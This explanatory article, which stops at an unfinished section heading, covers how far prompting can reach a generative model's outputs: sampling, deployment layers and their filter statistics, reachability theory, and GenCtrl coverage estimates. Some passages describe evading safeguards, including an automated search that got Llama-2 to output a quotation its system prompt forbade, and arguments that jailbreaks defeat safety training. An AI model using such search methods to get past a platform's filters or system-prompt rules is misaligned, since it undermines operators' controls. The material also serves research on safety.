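# How much of what a generative model has learned can users reach by prompting?

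## From prompt to output in a deployed system

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a very large collection of examples. OpenAI's chat assistant, ChatGPT, runs on models of this kind, and so do image generators such as Google's Imagen. Most people can use such a model only by writing a prompt, a description or instruction in ordinary language, and looking at what comes back. OpenAI says its users create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

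The output a user receives is a small part of what the model could have produced. Which part they receive depends on what the model learned in training and on the software that the company running it has put between the model and the user.

### The learned distribution

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model gives high probability to things that resemble the training examples and low probability to things that don't. The result is a probability distribution over possible outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the announcement of an earlier image generator, describes training on the "joint distribution of online images and text". A joint distribution gives a probability to every pairing of an image with a text. For example, a photograph of boats gets a fairly high probability when paired with "harbour at dusk" and a very low one when paired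 with "how to file a tax return".

A prompt fixes the text side of the pairing, leaving a conditional distribution, p(y | x), the probability of each output y given the prompt x. The learned distribution is the set of these distributions for all prompts after training, including later rounds in which developers reward the outputs that people prefer. Writing a different prompt changes which of these distributions the output comes from, but it doesn't change the model, because the developer already fixed all of the distributions during training.

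### Drawing an output

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler, a small routine outside the network, picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text, and the model computes again with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

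p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the sampler favours the most probable tokens. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, those values stay the same at T = 1. The probability of the likelier token rises to about 0.99 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.75 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, that probability approaches 1.

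Many image generators work by diffusion. They start from a grid of random numbers, called noise, and the network removes a little of the noise at each step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Others build pictures out of tokens, much as a language model builds text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the company's models before GPT Image 2 used 1,056 tokens for a square picture of medium quality.

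In all these cases the computer derives its randomness from a starting number, the seed. The same model, prompt, settings and seed should give the same output (small hardware differences aside), and a new seed gives a new random sample. People who use a chat product rarely see the seed. Google has let programmers set one for Imagen, but according to its reference page *Imagen API*, the seed is unavailable while Google's watermark is on and has no effect while automatic prompt rewriting is on, because the rewriter produces a new prompt each time.

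The support of a distribution is the set of all outputs with a probability above zero. A language model's last computation step usually gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, so the support includes every string of tokens up to the length limit, and membership in it means very little. Many samplers then exclude the least likely tokens. A common method called top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, say 0.99, and sets the rest to zero. An output can therefore be in the support of the model but outside the support of the system that serves it.

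The outputs that usually appear are a far smaller set, but "usually" has to describe kinds of output, because hardly any exact output is likely. If the sampler picks a token with probability 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the resulting text had a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, even though it is as ordinary as any text the model can write. A kind of output, such as a polite refusal or a picture of a cat facing left, can be likely, and people mostly have kinds in mind when they ask whether a model will give them something.

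### One request, layer by layer

Outside research, most people use a generative model through a deployed system, which combines the model with a system prompt, a prompt rewriter, filters and an interface. The platform is the company that runs this system, and it may also have developed the model. Users often reach the platform through a third party, the app builder, whose software sends requests to the platform through a programming interface (API).

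OpenAI's image generator is a good example because the company has published a fair amount about its parts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the tests and safeguards for the September 2026 version, describes the filters. The first layer applies to the training data, which OpenAI filters to reduce personal information and screens with classifiers to keep out some harmful material, including sexual content involving minors.

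Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a picture of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, an example from OpenAI's developer guide. The request first becomes part of a longer text that includes a system prompt. The platform or the app builder writes this prompt, which sets out the assistant's role and rules and is normally invisible to the user. The chat model conditions on the system prompt just as it does on the user's words, so the user writes only part of x in the notation above.

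Before the request goes to the image model, it passes through an input filter, a language model that checks it against OpenAI's policies. If the check finds a violation, the system refuses the request. The chat model also rewrites the request. In OpenAI's sample response for the cat and the otter, the new prompt has the otter wearing the scarf, makes both animals cute and friendly, and asks for a "warm, heartwarming style". The original didn't specify who had the scarf or mention a style. At xAI, the company behind the Grok models, the chat model also writes the image prompt and picks the aspect ratio, but an app builder who has an exact prompt can call the image model directly, as xAI's *Image generation* explains.

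OpenAI's system then runs a second check. A monitoring model that handles both text and images examines everything that goes into the image tool and stops generation if it finds a violation. Otherwise, the image model generates a picture, the same monitor examines it, and the user sees either the picture or a refusal. When the system blocks a request, the app builder's software can receive an error that gives the stage (input or output) and a coarse category such as violence. OpenAI advises app builders to keep the message to end users generic, so users may never learn which layer blocked their request.

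Other platforms arrange the steps differently. Microsoft offered DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model, on its Azure cloud service until March 2026. The rewriter ran before the content filter, and app builders could not switch it off, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*. Google's rewriter for Imagen is on by default, but app builders can switch it off, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*.

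| Layer | What it does | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fix the learned distribution | The model's developer |
| System prompt | Adds instructions to the user's text | The platform, or the app builder for its own app |
| Input filter | Blocks a request before generation | The platform; at OpenAI, app builders can choose a less restrictive level |
| Rewriter | Replaces the user's prompt | The platform; at Google, app builders can switch it off |
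| Sampler | Draws one output | The platform; app builders control some settings, sometimes including the seed |
| Output filter | Blocks a finished output | The platform, with the same choice of level at OpenAI |

The user supplies the prompt and any reference images, and decides whether to try again. App builders are getting more settings to control. Mediasat reports that Images 2.6, which has replaced version 2.5, lets them choose how much planning the model does before it draws.

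OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for an earlier version that show how much the outer layers change what users get. OpenAI's testers generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break the rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the pictures, or 22%, violated policy. The check on prompts would have caught 529 of these and the check on pictures 598. Together they would have caught 658, so the deployed system would have shown users the remaining 27.

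In the version's thinking mode, where the model reasons about a request before it draws, only 6.7% of the pictures violated policy before filtering, because OpenAI had trained that mode to turn requests for forbidden pictures into harmless ones. The filters then missed a larger share of the violations, so about 0.8% of all pictures were violations that reached users, against 0.9% in the standard mode. Two systems can therefore show users nearly the same share of forbidden pictures even when different layers prevent most of the violations.

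OpenAI ran these tests itself, using hostile prompts and an automated grader, and the percentages depend on the test. On OpenAI's September prompts, Images 2.0 let through 1.64%, nearly twice the April figure. The more precise variant of Images 2.5 let through 1.09%, but OpenAI did not find the difference from 2.0 statistically significant. Neither evaluation counts the harmless pictures that the filters also stopped.

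### A toy model

Real systems have far too many possible outputs to list, so this example uses a small invented system with four kinds of output. A is common, B is less common under a plain prompt, and C is rare. A user wants C, and the platform forbids D. The user knows up to three prompts, and no filter is in place yet.

| | A | B | C | D | Expected tries for C | Expected tries for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
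| Prompt 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 101 | 10,000 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 20.4 | 1,000 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 5 |

The last two columns use the formula E = 1/p, where p is the probability of the wanted output on each try and E is the expected number of tries up to and including the first success. The user always makes one try. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the user is back at the start, with an expected E tries still to go. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, and solving for E gives 1/p. For C, that is 1/0.0099, or about 101 tries, with prompt 1, and 1/0.60, or about 1.7, with prompt 3.

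The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a user who makes 101 tries with prompt 1, the average number needed, has about a 63% chance of getting C. A 95% chance takes 302 tries with prompt 1 and four with prompt 3. OpenAI lists $0.053 for a medium-quality square picture from GPT Image 2, so C costs about $5.35 on average with prompt 1 and 9 cents with prompt 3. These figures exclude the time spent looking through the pictures.

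The expected number of tries is 1/p only if the tries are independent. Repeating a request with the same seed isn't an independent try, because it produces the same picture. A follow-up in the same conversation ("again, but darker") isn't independent either, because the earlier exchange is now part of x and changes the probabilities. Users often want that change when they send a follow-up.

The sampler also affects which outputs users can reach. With top-p at 0.99, prompt 1 yields only A and B, because their probabilities already add up to 0.99, so C never appears however many times the user tries. Under prompt 3, the same setting keeps all four outputs. Prompt 3 is the best way to reach C, but it is also by far the best way to reach D, raising D's probability from one in ten thousand to one in five. A platform that wants to keep D from its users therefore has a reason to distrust the prompt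 that is most useful to someone looking for C.

Someone who knows only prompt 1 has about a 74% chance of seeing thirty pictures without a single C, and might reasonably conclude that the model can't make it. Three terms distinguish the possible meanings of "can't". An output is producible if the model can generate it, even if no user can find a way to get it. It is reachable if at least one permitted prompt yields it with a stated probability or within a stated number of tries. An output the model can produce is steerable to the degree that real people who want it get close to it.

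## Whether some prompt exists for a given output

Researchers who ask whether a prompt exists for a given output often remove the sampler's randomness by setting the temperature to zero. The model then picks the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. In the toy system above, prompt 1 would always give A, prompt 2 would give B and prompt 3 would give C. No prompt would give D, so this user couldn't reach it, although it is in the model's support.

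Nobody can list the prompts of a real model in the same way, so researchers have searched for prompts, proved theorems about parts of the network, and used counting arguments.

### Definitions from control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies whether an operator can bring a machine into a desired state by adjusting its inputs. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied its vocabulary to language models. Their system starts from an initial text x₀ that the user can't change. The user adds a control input u, a string of tokens, and the model generates an output y from both texts.

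An output y is reachable from x₀ if some prompt u makes the model produce it. The reachable output set R(x₀) contains all such outputs, and Rₖ(x₀) contains those reachable with a prompt of at most k tokens. The model has to generate y itself, so typing y into the text doesn't count as reaching it.

A model is output controllable if R(x₀) contains every possible string for every x₀. Nobody can test that directly, since the strings are far too numerous, so Bhargava and colleagues also defined a statistical version. Take a dataset of pairs, each with an initial text and a wanted output. The model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if, for a random pair,

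Pr[y ∉ Rₖ(x₀)] ≤ ε

If ten tokens are enough for 97 pairs out of 100, the model is 10-0.03 controllable on that dataset. The value of ε depends on the dataset as much as on the model, and it will be smaller if the dataset contains likely continuations than if it contains unlikely ones. The definition also ignores how hard the prompt u is to find, so a string of gibberish that would take impractically long to find counts as much as an ordinary request.

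### When fixed text outweighs the prompt

Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit on how control tokens added to a fixed text can affect self-attention, the operation that passes information between tokens in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Self-attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1. More weight on the control tokens therefore means less on the fixed text.

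Suppose the user wants the layer to output a target vector Y* at position i of the fixed text. The fixed text contributes something of its own there, and part of that contribution points away from the target, at right angles to it. The control tokens have to cancel that part. They can't if

‖Y⊥ᵢ‖ > kγᵢ, where γᵢ = (e^α / gᵢ) σᵥMᵤ

Here ‖Y⊥ᵢ‖ is the size of the off-target part when the layer sees only the fixed text, k is the number of control tokens, and gᵢ is the total attention, before rescaling, that position i gives to the fixed text. e^α is an upper limit on the attention one control token can attract, and σᵥMᵤ is an upper limit on the size of the vector it can contribute.

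The inequality follows from bounds on the attention shares. The control tokens receive at most ke^α of attention against gᵢ for the fixed text, so their share of the average is at most ke^α/(gᵢ + ke^α), and they contribute at most that share times σᵥMᵤ. The fixed text keeps a share of at least gᵢ/(gᵢ + ke^α), so at least that fraction of its off-target part remains. The control tokens cannot cancel this remainder when it is larger than the most they can contribute. Multiplying both sides of that condition by the common denominator and dividing by gᵢ gives the inequality.

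As an illustration, suppose gᵢ = 10, e^α = 2 and σᵥMᵤ = 1, so that γᵢ = 0.2. If the off-target part has size 1.5, no prompt of seven tokens or fewer can cancel it, because 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. At eight tokens, the bound no longer rules out the target. If a longer fixed text doubles gᵢ to 20 and changes nothing else, γᵢ falls to 0.1 and the bound rules out every prompt of up to 14 tokens.

This theorem covers only a single attention layer, so it can't be read as a result about long system prompts, which users can't change. A working model stacks many such layers with other computations in between, and Bhargava and colleagues call the analysis of the whole stack an open problem. Even for a single layer, a target that the bound doesn't exclude may still be unreachable. A later review, *When control meets large language models* (2026), describes the subject similarly, with theory giving upper bounds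 on the reachable set of self-attention and successful prompts giving lower bounds.

### Single tokens in three older models

For the lower bounds, Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, models from 2023 with roughly 7, 7 and 40 billion weights. The initial texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and in the main test they were 8 to 32 tokens long. The wanted output was always a single token. An automated search looked for prompts of at most ten tokens that made this token the model's first choice, with these success rates:

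| Wanted token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model ranked highest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any token, picked evenly from likeliest to least likely | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The top row is based on 5,000 pairs for each smaller model and 500 for Falcon-40b. The middle row uses only 25 initial texts for the smaller models and ten for Falcon-40b, each paired with 75 wanted tokens. The bottom row is based on 616 pairs.

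Within this range, each additional prompt token cut the share of failures by a roughly constant factor. A token's original rank was a poor predictor of how long the prompt had to be. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four added tokens or fewer, and among the randomly picked tokens that the search reached, the required length hardly depended on the starting rank. A very low probability under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that no other prompt will produce the token.

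All these percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. The 97% is the easiest result to get, because a model trained to predict the next token will often rank the right one high even without steering. The 46% is a better measure of how much of the whole vocabulary prompts can reach. The search found no prompt for over half of the tokens picked in that test, either because no prompt of ten tokens works for them or because the search missed it.

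In some models, a few tokens are out of reach under greedy decoding. A model scores each token by comparing an internal vector with a vector stored for that token. If one token's stored vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Models that add a fixed amount to each token's score need a slightly different test. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) checked 150 public models for such tokens and found them in 13 of the 143 translation models and none of the seven language models. The affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy.

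That makes this kind of geometry an unlikely explanation for Falcon-7b's missing half, though Grivas and colleagues did their work before Falcon existed. Their check is also easier to pass than a prompt search, because a token passes if any internal vector would put it first, even if no prompt can produce that vector.

The search placed the added tokens in front of the initial text, and Bhargava and colleagues chose that order partly because it is relevant to writing system prompts. In a chat product, the user's words come after the system prompt, so the 97% is closer to a measurement of what the author of a system prompt could do than of what a user could do.

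### Reaching a meaning instead of an exact string

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) considers whether prompts exist for "meaningful sentences", which it defines as whatever one can make by combining, completing and cutting up sentence fragments found on the Internet. These sentences needn't be true or even sensible, as long as a person could have written and posted them. The paper defines a meaning as a set of sentences that the model's own classification treats as equivalent, so a user reaches a meaning by getting any sentence in the set. This is closer to what people want from a chatbot than getting an exact string.

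Soatto and colleagues also treat outputs as sampled. A sentence belongs to the θ-reachable set if its probability is at least θ. When θ is tiny, this requires little more than a nonzero probability. Their definition of controllability is much stronger. It requires that every meaningful sentence have a starting input that makes it nearly certain (θ ≈ 1) within a limited number of steps. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings.

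The conclusion depends largely on Soatto and colleagues' assumption that a well-trained model is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that leads to it. They don't prove this assumption, but they do prove how surjectivity and controllability are related. If a user can control the last few tokens of a conversation, then for any choice of the most recent tokens and any given next output, some choice of the earlier tokens must be able to produce that output.

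The condition that would guarantee control is far more demanding. With the rest of the conversation fixed, the possible values of one particular token would have to match the model's possible next outputs one to one. Ordinary conversations don't seem to meet this condition, because changing one word far back in a long chat usually doesn't change the next token, so two different words lead to the same output.

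Another problem with the postulate is that it describes the map from strings of a fixed length to strings of the same length as surjective but not one-to-one. This is impossible for a deterministic map from a finite set to itself, because if two inputs share an output, some other output has no input. The postulate can hold only if the sampler's randomness is included, which again raises the question of how small the probabilities are.

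*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) summarises the result as showing that every meaning is reachable in theory, under idealised assumptions, but with probabilities that may be negligible in practice. Bhargava and colleagues objected that the result leaves out gibberish inputs and outputs. *GenCtrl* (2026) groups the result with theories that often rely on impractical assumptions, and estimates reachable sets by sampling instead.

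### Surjectivity with vectors as inputs

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that several building blocks of real networks are "almost always" surjective. This means that, for a given architecture, the weight settings for which surjectivity fails take up zero volume among all possible settings, much as a line takes up no area in a plane. The definition also lets a network miss a set of outputs that has zero volume. Since training involves a lot of chance, a trained network is extremely unlikely to land on one of the exceptions, whatever its training data were and however much safety training it had.

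A simplified form of attention called Retention is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. Standard attention on its own is not surjective, and neither are simple two-layer networks with the usual activation functions. For any continuous function f, x + f(LN(x)) is surjective, where LN rescales a vector to a standard size. Most modern transformers use this arrangement, called Pre-LayerNorm, in every block. Chaining surjective functions gives another surjective function, so a whole stack of these blocks is surjective too.

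The proof for Pre-LayerNorm must show that every target y has an input x with x + f(LN(x)) = y, or equivalently x = y − f(LN(x)). LN keeps its output within a fixed size, so the norm of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M. The right-hand side therefore maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself sends at least one point to itself, and that point is the required input. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding it.

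Training tends to push weight matrices towards low rank, and if they reached it, some outputs would have no input. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that trained matrices only come close to low rank, so the inputs still exist, but some of them may have to be very large or highly unusual.

These results apply to inputs like the x in the proof, which can be any point in a continuous space. A person typing a prompt can supply only the vectors that the model stores for its tokens, perhaps 50,000 points in that space. Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems don't apply directly to prompts.

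Their experiment with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, shows how much freedom the vectors give. It used 45 targets: twenty sentences of up to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. A program found input vectors for all 45, taking about ten seconds per token. GPT-2 can't have seen the newspaper sentences in training. But the program could adjust a separate input vector for each target word, and the model never had to continue from its own output, which it must do when it writes an answer.

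For generation in the usual sense, Jiang and Haghtalab proved the opposite. Each transformer block adds only a bounded amount to the vector it receives, so the whole stack can move a vector at most a fixed distance C. If the model feeds its first output vector b₁ back in to compute a second, b₂, then ‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C, so no input yields a pair further apart than that. This result is also about vectors and doesn't identify any sentence that is out of reach. It shows that surjectivity for one pass through the network doesn't carry over to two passes or to a whole answer.

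For images, the theorem covers diffusion models whose denoising steps add no further randomness. For almost all settings of the weights, nearly every image has a starting noise that leads to it. But users of an image generator supply only words and at most a seed. A 32-bit seed gives each prompt about 4.3 billion possible starting noise grids out of a continuous range. The theorem is good evidence that such a model can produce almost any picture, but it has no bearing on whether a prompt will produce it.

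Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone isn't a sufficient defence. This inference is strongest for models with public weights, because anyone running one can feed it any vectors they like. It is weaker when users can only type text.

### The counting limit

Real prompts are finite strings of tokens, and that alone sets a limit. Greedy decoding turns each prompt into one output, so users can't reach more outputs than they have prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vᵏ prompts of k tokens and Vⁿ outputs of n tokens. The share of outputs within reach is therefore at most

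Vᵏ / Vⁿ = Vᵏ⁻ⁿ

For a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, prompts of ten tokens and outputs of 20 tokens, this limit is 50,000⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. Including shorter prompts changes it very little. The limit holds for every model with that vocabulary, regardless of its size or training.

If sampling is allowed again, and "reachable" means a probability of at least 1% per try, each prompt can reach at most 100 outputs, because the probabilities of its outputs add up to 1. The share of outputs that some prompt can reach therefore rises to only about 10⁻⁴⁵.

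The same arithmetic shows why results for single tokens don't extend to whole answers. There are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens and only 50,000 single tokens to reach, so counting doesn't rule out any of those tokens. For an answer of 20 tokens, one prompt has to produce the right token at all 20 steps. If a user could instead enter a new prompt before every token, and each prompt worked 97% of the time independently of the others, the user would get all 20 tokens right about 54% of the time. The user would also have to specify the answer token by token.

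Full output controllability, which means that some prompt can produce any given string from any starting text, is also impossible for a deterministic model with a limited context window (the number of tokens it can handle at once). If the prompt and the answer have to fit into the window together, an answer that fills more than half of it must come from a shorter prompt. Each prompt produces only one answer, and there are fewer of these shorter prompts than possible answers of that length, so some answers can't be reached.

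Nearly all of these strings, however, are gibberish that nobody wants. Suppose that only about 20 tokens would continue a text sensibly at each step. The number is invented, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. Then there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, sensible outputs of 20 tokens, far fewer than the 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. With that many prompts, the limit excludes no sensible output until the outputs reach 37 tokens.

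This answer works only if users are willing to type gibberish. If their prompts have to be sensible too, there are only 20¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens, or about 10¹³, and these prompts can produce at most one in 10¹³ of the sensible outputs of 20 tokens. Bhargava and colleagues did not limit their searches to sensible prompts, which is one reason to be careful about applying their percentages to people.

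The counting limit usually matters little, because people seldom want one exact string. Someone who asks for a 500-token summary of the French Revolution will be happy with any of an enormous number of texts, so one prompt that produces any of them is enough. The limit matters when someone needs exact wording, as a poet or a lawyer may. Assuming again that there are 20 sensible continuations per step, there are about 10⁶⁵⁰ sensible texts of 500 tokens. To have a separate prompt for each, users would need prompts of at least 139 tokens, even if they could type gibberish.

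A long enough prompt can also contain the text itself. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* that a model that is good at repeating will output whatever string someone asks it to repeat. It is then almost trivial that some prompt exists, at least for text that fits in the prompt, but the user gets nothing they didn't already have.

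Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore divide the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly, and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the model has memorised the text. On the models they tested, an automated search found prompts shorter than the text itself for many famous quotations. Text that appeared online after the models were trained had low ratios. For these quotations, the weights hold most of the information, so the prompt only has to indicate which quotation to output. A model can also generate a long output from a short prompt by following a rule, as when asked to count from 1 to 1,000. The counting limit restricts how many long outputs short prompts can reach, and what the model has learned determines which ones.

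### From an existing prompt to one that someone can find

Even if a prompt for the wanted output exists, users may be unable to find it. If exactly one ten-token prompt worked and nothing hinted at which one, a computer testing a billion prompts per second would need about 10³⁰ years on average to find it. People narrow the search by describing what they want, since the model has learned to connect descriptions with the things described. But this helps only when the working prompt resembles a description, which none of the existence results guarantees.

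The automated searches started from the exact output, which many users don't have. For one token and a model with 7 billion weights, Bhargava and colleagues report search times of a few minutes on a data-centre chip, depending on the length of the prompt. A user looking for an answer they don't yet know can't run this kind of search, and a successful search for a known text only gets the model to repeat it. Jiang and Haghtalab consider robots a more serious case, because a person may know exactly which movement they want and the movement itself can do damage.

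Schwarzschild and colleagues also give a small example of a working prompt that an ordinary user would miss. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model from 2023, a system prompt that told it not to give famous quotes, and it then refused a plain request for one. The search still found a prompt that produced the quotation, by adding a few word fragments that hardly anyone would think to type. A platform that tested only plain requests might have concluded that the model couldn't supply the quotation.

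Jiang and Haghtalab doubt that the difficulty of finding the right input offers much protection. They write that the search may be intractable in the worst case, but an attacker needs to succeed only sometimes, and the many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) suggest that a lack of computing power rarely stops people. This argument is persuasive for jailbreaks, where any of a huge number of forbidden answers counts as a success, but less so for someone who wants one particular paragraph or picture.

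Many people know only part of what they want, such as an opening line or a rough plot. Jiang and Haghtalab suggest measuring how much of an output someone has to know, and how many tries they need, to find an input that produces something close to it. Existence theorems don't provide these measurements, and getting them for ordinary users requires studies of real people writing prompts.

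## How much of a range of outputs ordinary prompts cover

Researchers can send a model many readable requests and see the range of answers it gives, rather than search for one prompt that works. *GenCtrl*, a January 2026 paper from Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford that also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, does this with statistical guarantees. The method measures one property of each answer, such as its length, and estimates how much of that property's range users can get by asking. It needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works for both language models and image generators.

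### A conversation as a control process

A conversation begins with a starting text x₀. The user sends a message u₀, the model answers with x₁, the user replies with u₁, and so on. Each answer depends on everything before it. A fixed rule h, called the readout, turns the answer at turn t into a measured value yₜ = h(xₜ). The readout can count characters, or it can be another neural network that rates a text's formality from 0 to 1.

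The reachable set from x₀ now contains measured values instead of exact strings. It includes every value that some sequence of user messages produces at turn t. On a continuous scale, the method allows an error of γ, so with γ = 0.1, a text that scores 0.7 counts as reaching every value from 0.6 to 0.8. To keep the count finite, the method divides the scale into N bins of width γ.

Full controllability would again mean reaching the whole range from every start, which nobody can test. *GenCtrl* therefore defines the α-controllable set as the bins that users can reach from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starts. The paper's example has four possible starts (an empty one, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey"), and the user can ask for sentences of length 1 to 10. If users can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three of the four starts, not necessarily the same three for each length, those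 lengths make up the α-controllable set for α = 0.25.

Coverage is the share of the whole range that lies in the controllable set, 40% in this example. Calibration is how closely the measured value follows the request. The researchers measure it with correlations and the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the requested and measured values.

A model can cover a whole range of outputs and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model that answered every request for n words with 11 − n words would cover all lengths from 1 to 10, and a user who noticed the pattern could get any of them. A model that ignored the request and picked a length at random would also cover the whole range, given enough tries, but its user couldn't choose the length.

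### How many conversations the estimate takes

To estimate the reachable set from one start, the method draws user messages at random from a chosen distribution, runs the conversation m times and keeps every value that appears. It can't promise to find very rare values, so it aims only for bins with a probability of at least p. To find all of those, with a failure chance of at most δ_R, it needs

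m ≥ max(N, log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p))

The chance that a bin with probability at least p stays empty after m independent samples is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance that at least one of them stays empty is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ_R and solving for m gives the expression with the logarithms.

With 20 bins, p = 0.01 and δ_R = 0.05, one start takes 597 samples. Using 100 bins would raise that only to 757, but lowering p to 0.001 would raise it to 5,989. (An illustration in *GenCtrl* about a toxicity score, with eight bins, p = 0.001 and the same failure chance, asks for 2,204 samples. The formula gives 5,073.)

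The bound is conservative. The researchers treated 10,000 answers from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, as the true distribution and ran the procedure 200 times. The formula required 104 samples, but about 40 would have been enough.

For the controllable set, the method repeats this for k randomly chosen starts and keeps only the bins that it reached from every one of them. The theorem asks for

k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

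Here ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, with each wrong bin weighted by the share of starts that reach it, and δ_C is the chance that an unlucky choice of starts makes the estimate exceed that limit. The formula works because a bin reachable from less than a share 1 − α of the starts remains in the estimate after k starts with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. For α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, k is 57.

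All 57 reachable sets have to be right at once, so the theorem guarantees an overall confidence of only (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ. If δ_R, the failure chance for each start, is 0.05, the guarantee is close to useless, because 0.95⁵⁷ is about 0.05. δ_R therefore has to be much smaller. At δ_R = 0.0005, each start takes 1,055 samples, and the overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.9995⁵⁷, or about 0.92. The whole estimate then takes 57 × 1,055 = 60,135 conversations, less than twice as many as before, even though δ_R is a hundred times smaller.

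The published proof seems to have a gap here. It bounds the chance that a single wrong bin survives, but the chance of error adds up over all the wrong bins. The gap matters little in the worked example. If the 57 reachable sets are accurate, the chance that any of the 20 bins wrongly survives is at most 20 × 0.9⁵⁷, which is still about 5%.

### Formality, length and even numbers

The main experiment used three chat models with 3 or 4 billion weights: SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, and Gemma3-4B. The user's first message asked for a story with a randomly chosen percentage of formality, and a separate network scored the result. If the story was too formal or too informal, an automatic reply said so and gave both the requested and the actual score. This continued for up to five turns. Another model wrote 61 conversation openings, and the researchers ran 204 conversations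 from each, for a total of 12,444 per chat model and prompt type.

None of the three models was fully controllable within five turns when the first message contained no examples. All three leaned towards formal text, although the range they covered grew during the conversation. With five examples, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, and SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. Full coverage takes only five well-spaced texts from each starting point, because each text counts as covering 10 percentage points on either side of its score.

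The researchers ran the same kind of test on three other properties. The table gives the coverage *GenCtrl* reports with five examples after five turns. The figures in brackets are for sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and the others are for greedy decoding.

| Property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | 57% (68%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Length of a string, 1 to 10 characters | 40% (40%) | 50% (50%) | 80% (80%) |
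| Average word length in a sentence, 2 to 10 letters | 18% (51%) | 7% (9%) | 61% (64%) |
| Even or odd number | 0% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 50% (100%) |

A model's coverage of one property is a poor predictor of its coverage of another. Qwen3-4B has perfect coverage of formality and of even and odd numbers but almost none of word length, where it tended to repeat stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

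SmolLM3-3B's coverage for even and odd numbers was 0%, although *GenCtrl* reports that it gave the right kind of number with high average accuracy. The estimate excludes a value if any of the 61 starts fails to reach it, so one failure for "even" and one for "odd" are enough to reduce coverage to zero. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* misreads this result when it concludes that the model "fails completely" at the task.

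This rule also makes the estimate stricter than the definition of the controllable set. With α = 0.1, a value reachable from 95% of starts belongs in the set. But the chance that 61 random starts all reach it is 0.95⁶¹, or about 4%, so the estimate will nearly always leave it out. *GenCtrl* says that its estimate has no false negatives, which seems right only for values reachable from practically every start. High coverage is therefore good evidence that users can reach most of a range wherever they start, but coverage may be low only because a few starts reach little of the range.

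With sampling, all three models reached 100% coverage on even and odd numbers, but their answers became more scattered and followed the requests less closely. A model that sometimes gives an odd number when asked for an even one will reach "odd" from more starts, which raises its coverage without giving the user more control.

### When examples and corrections help

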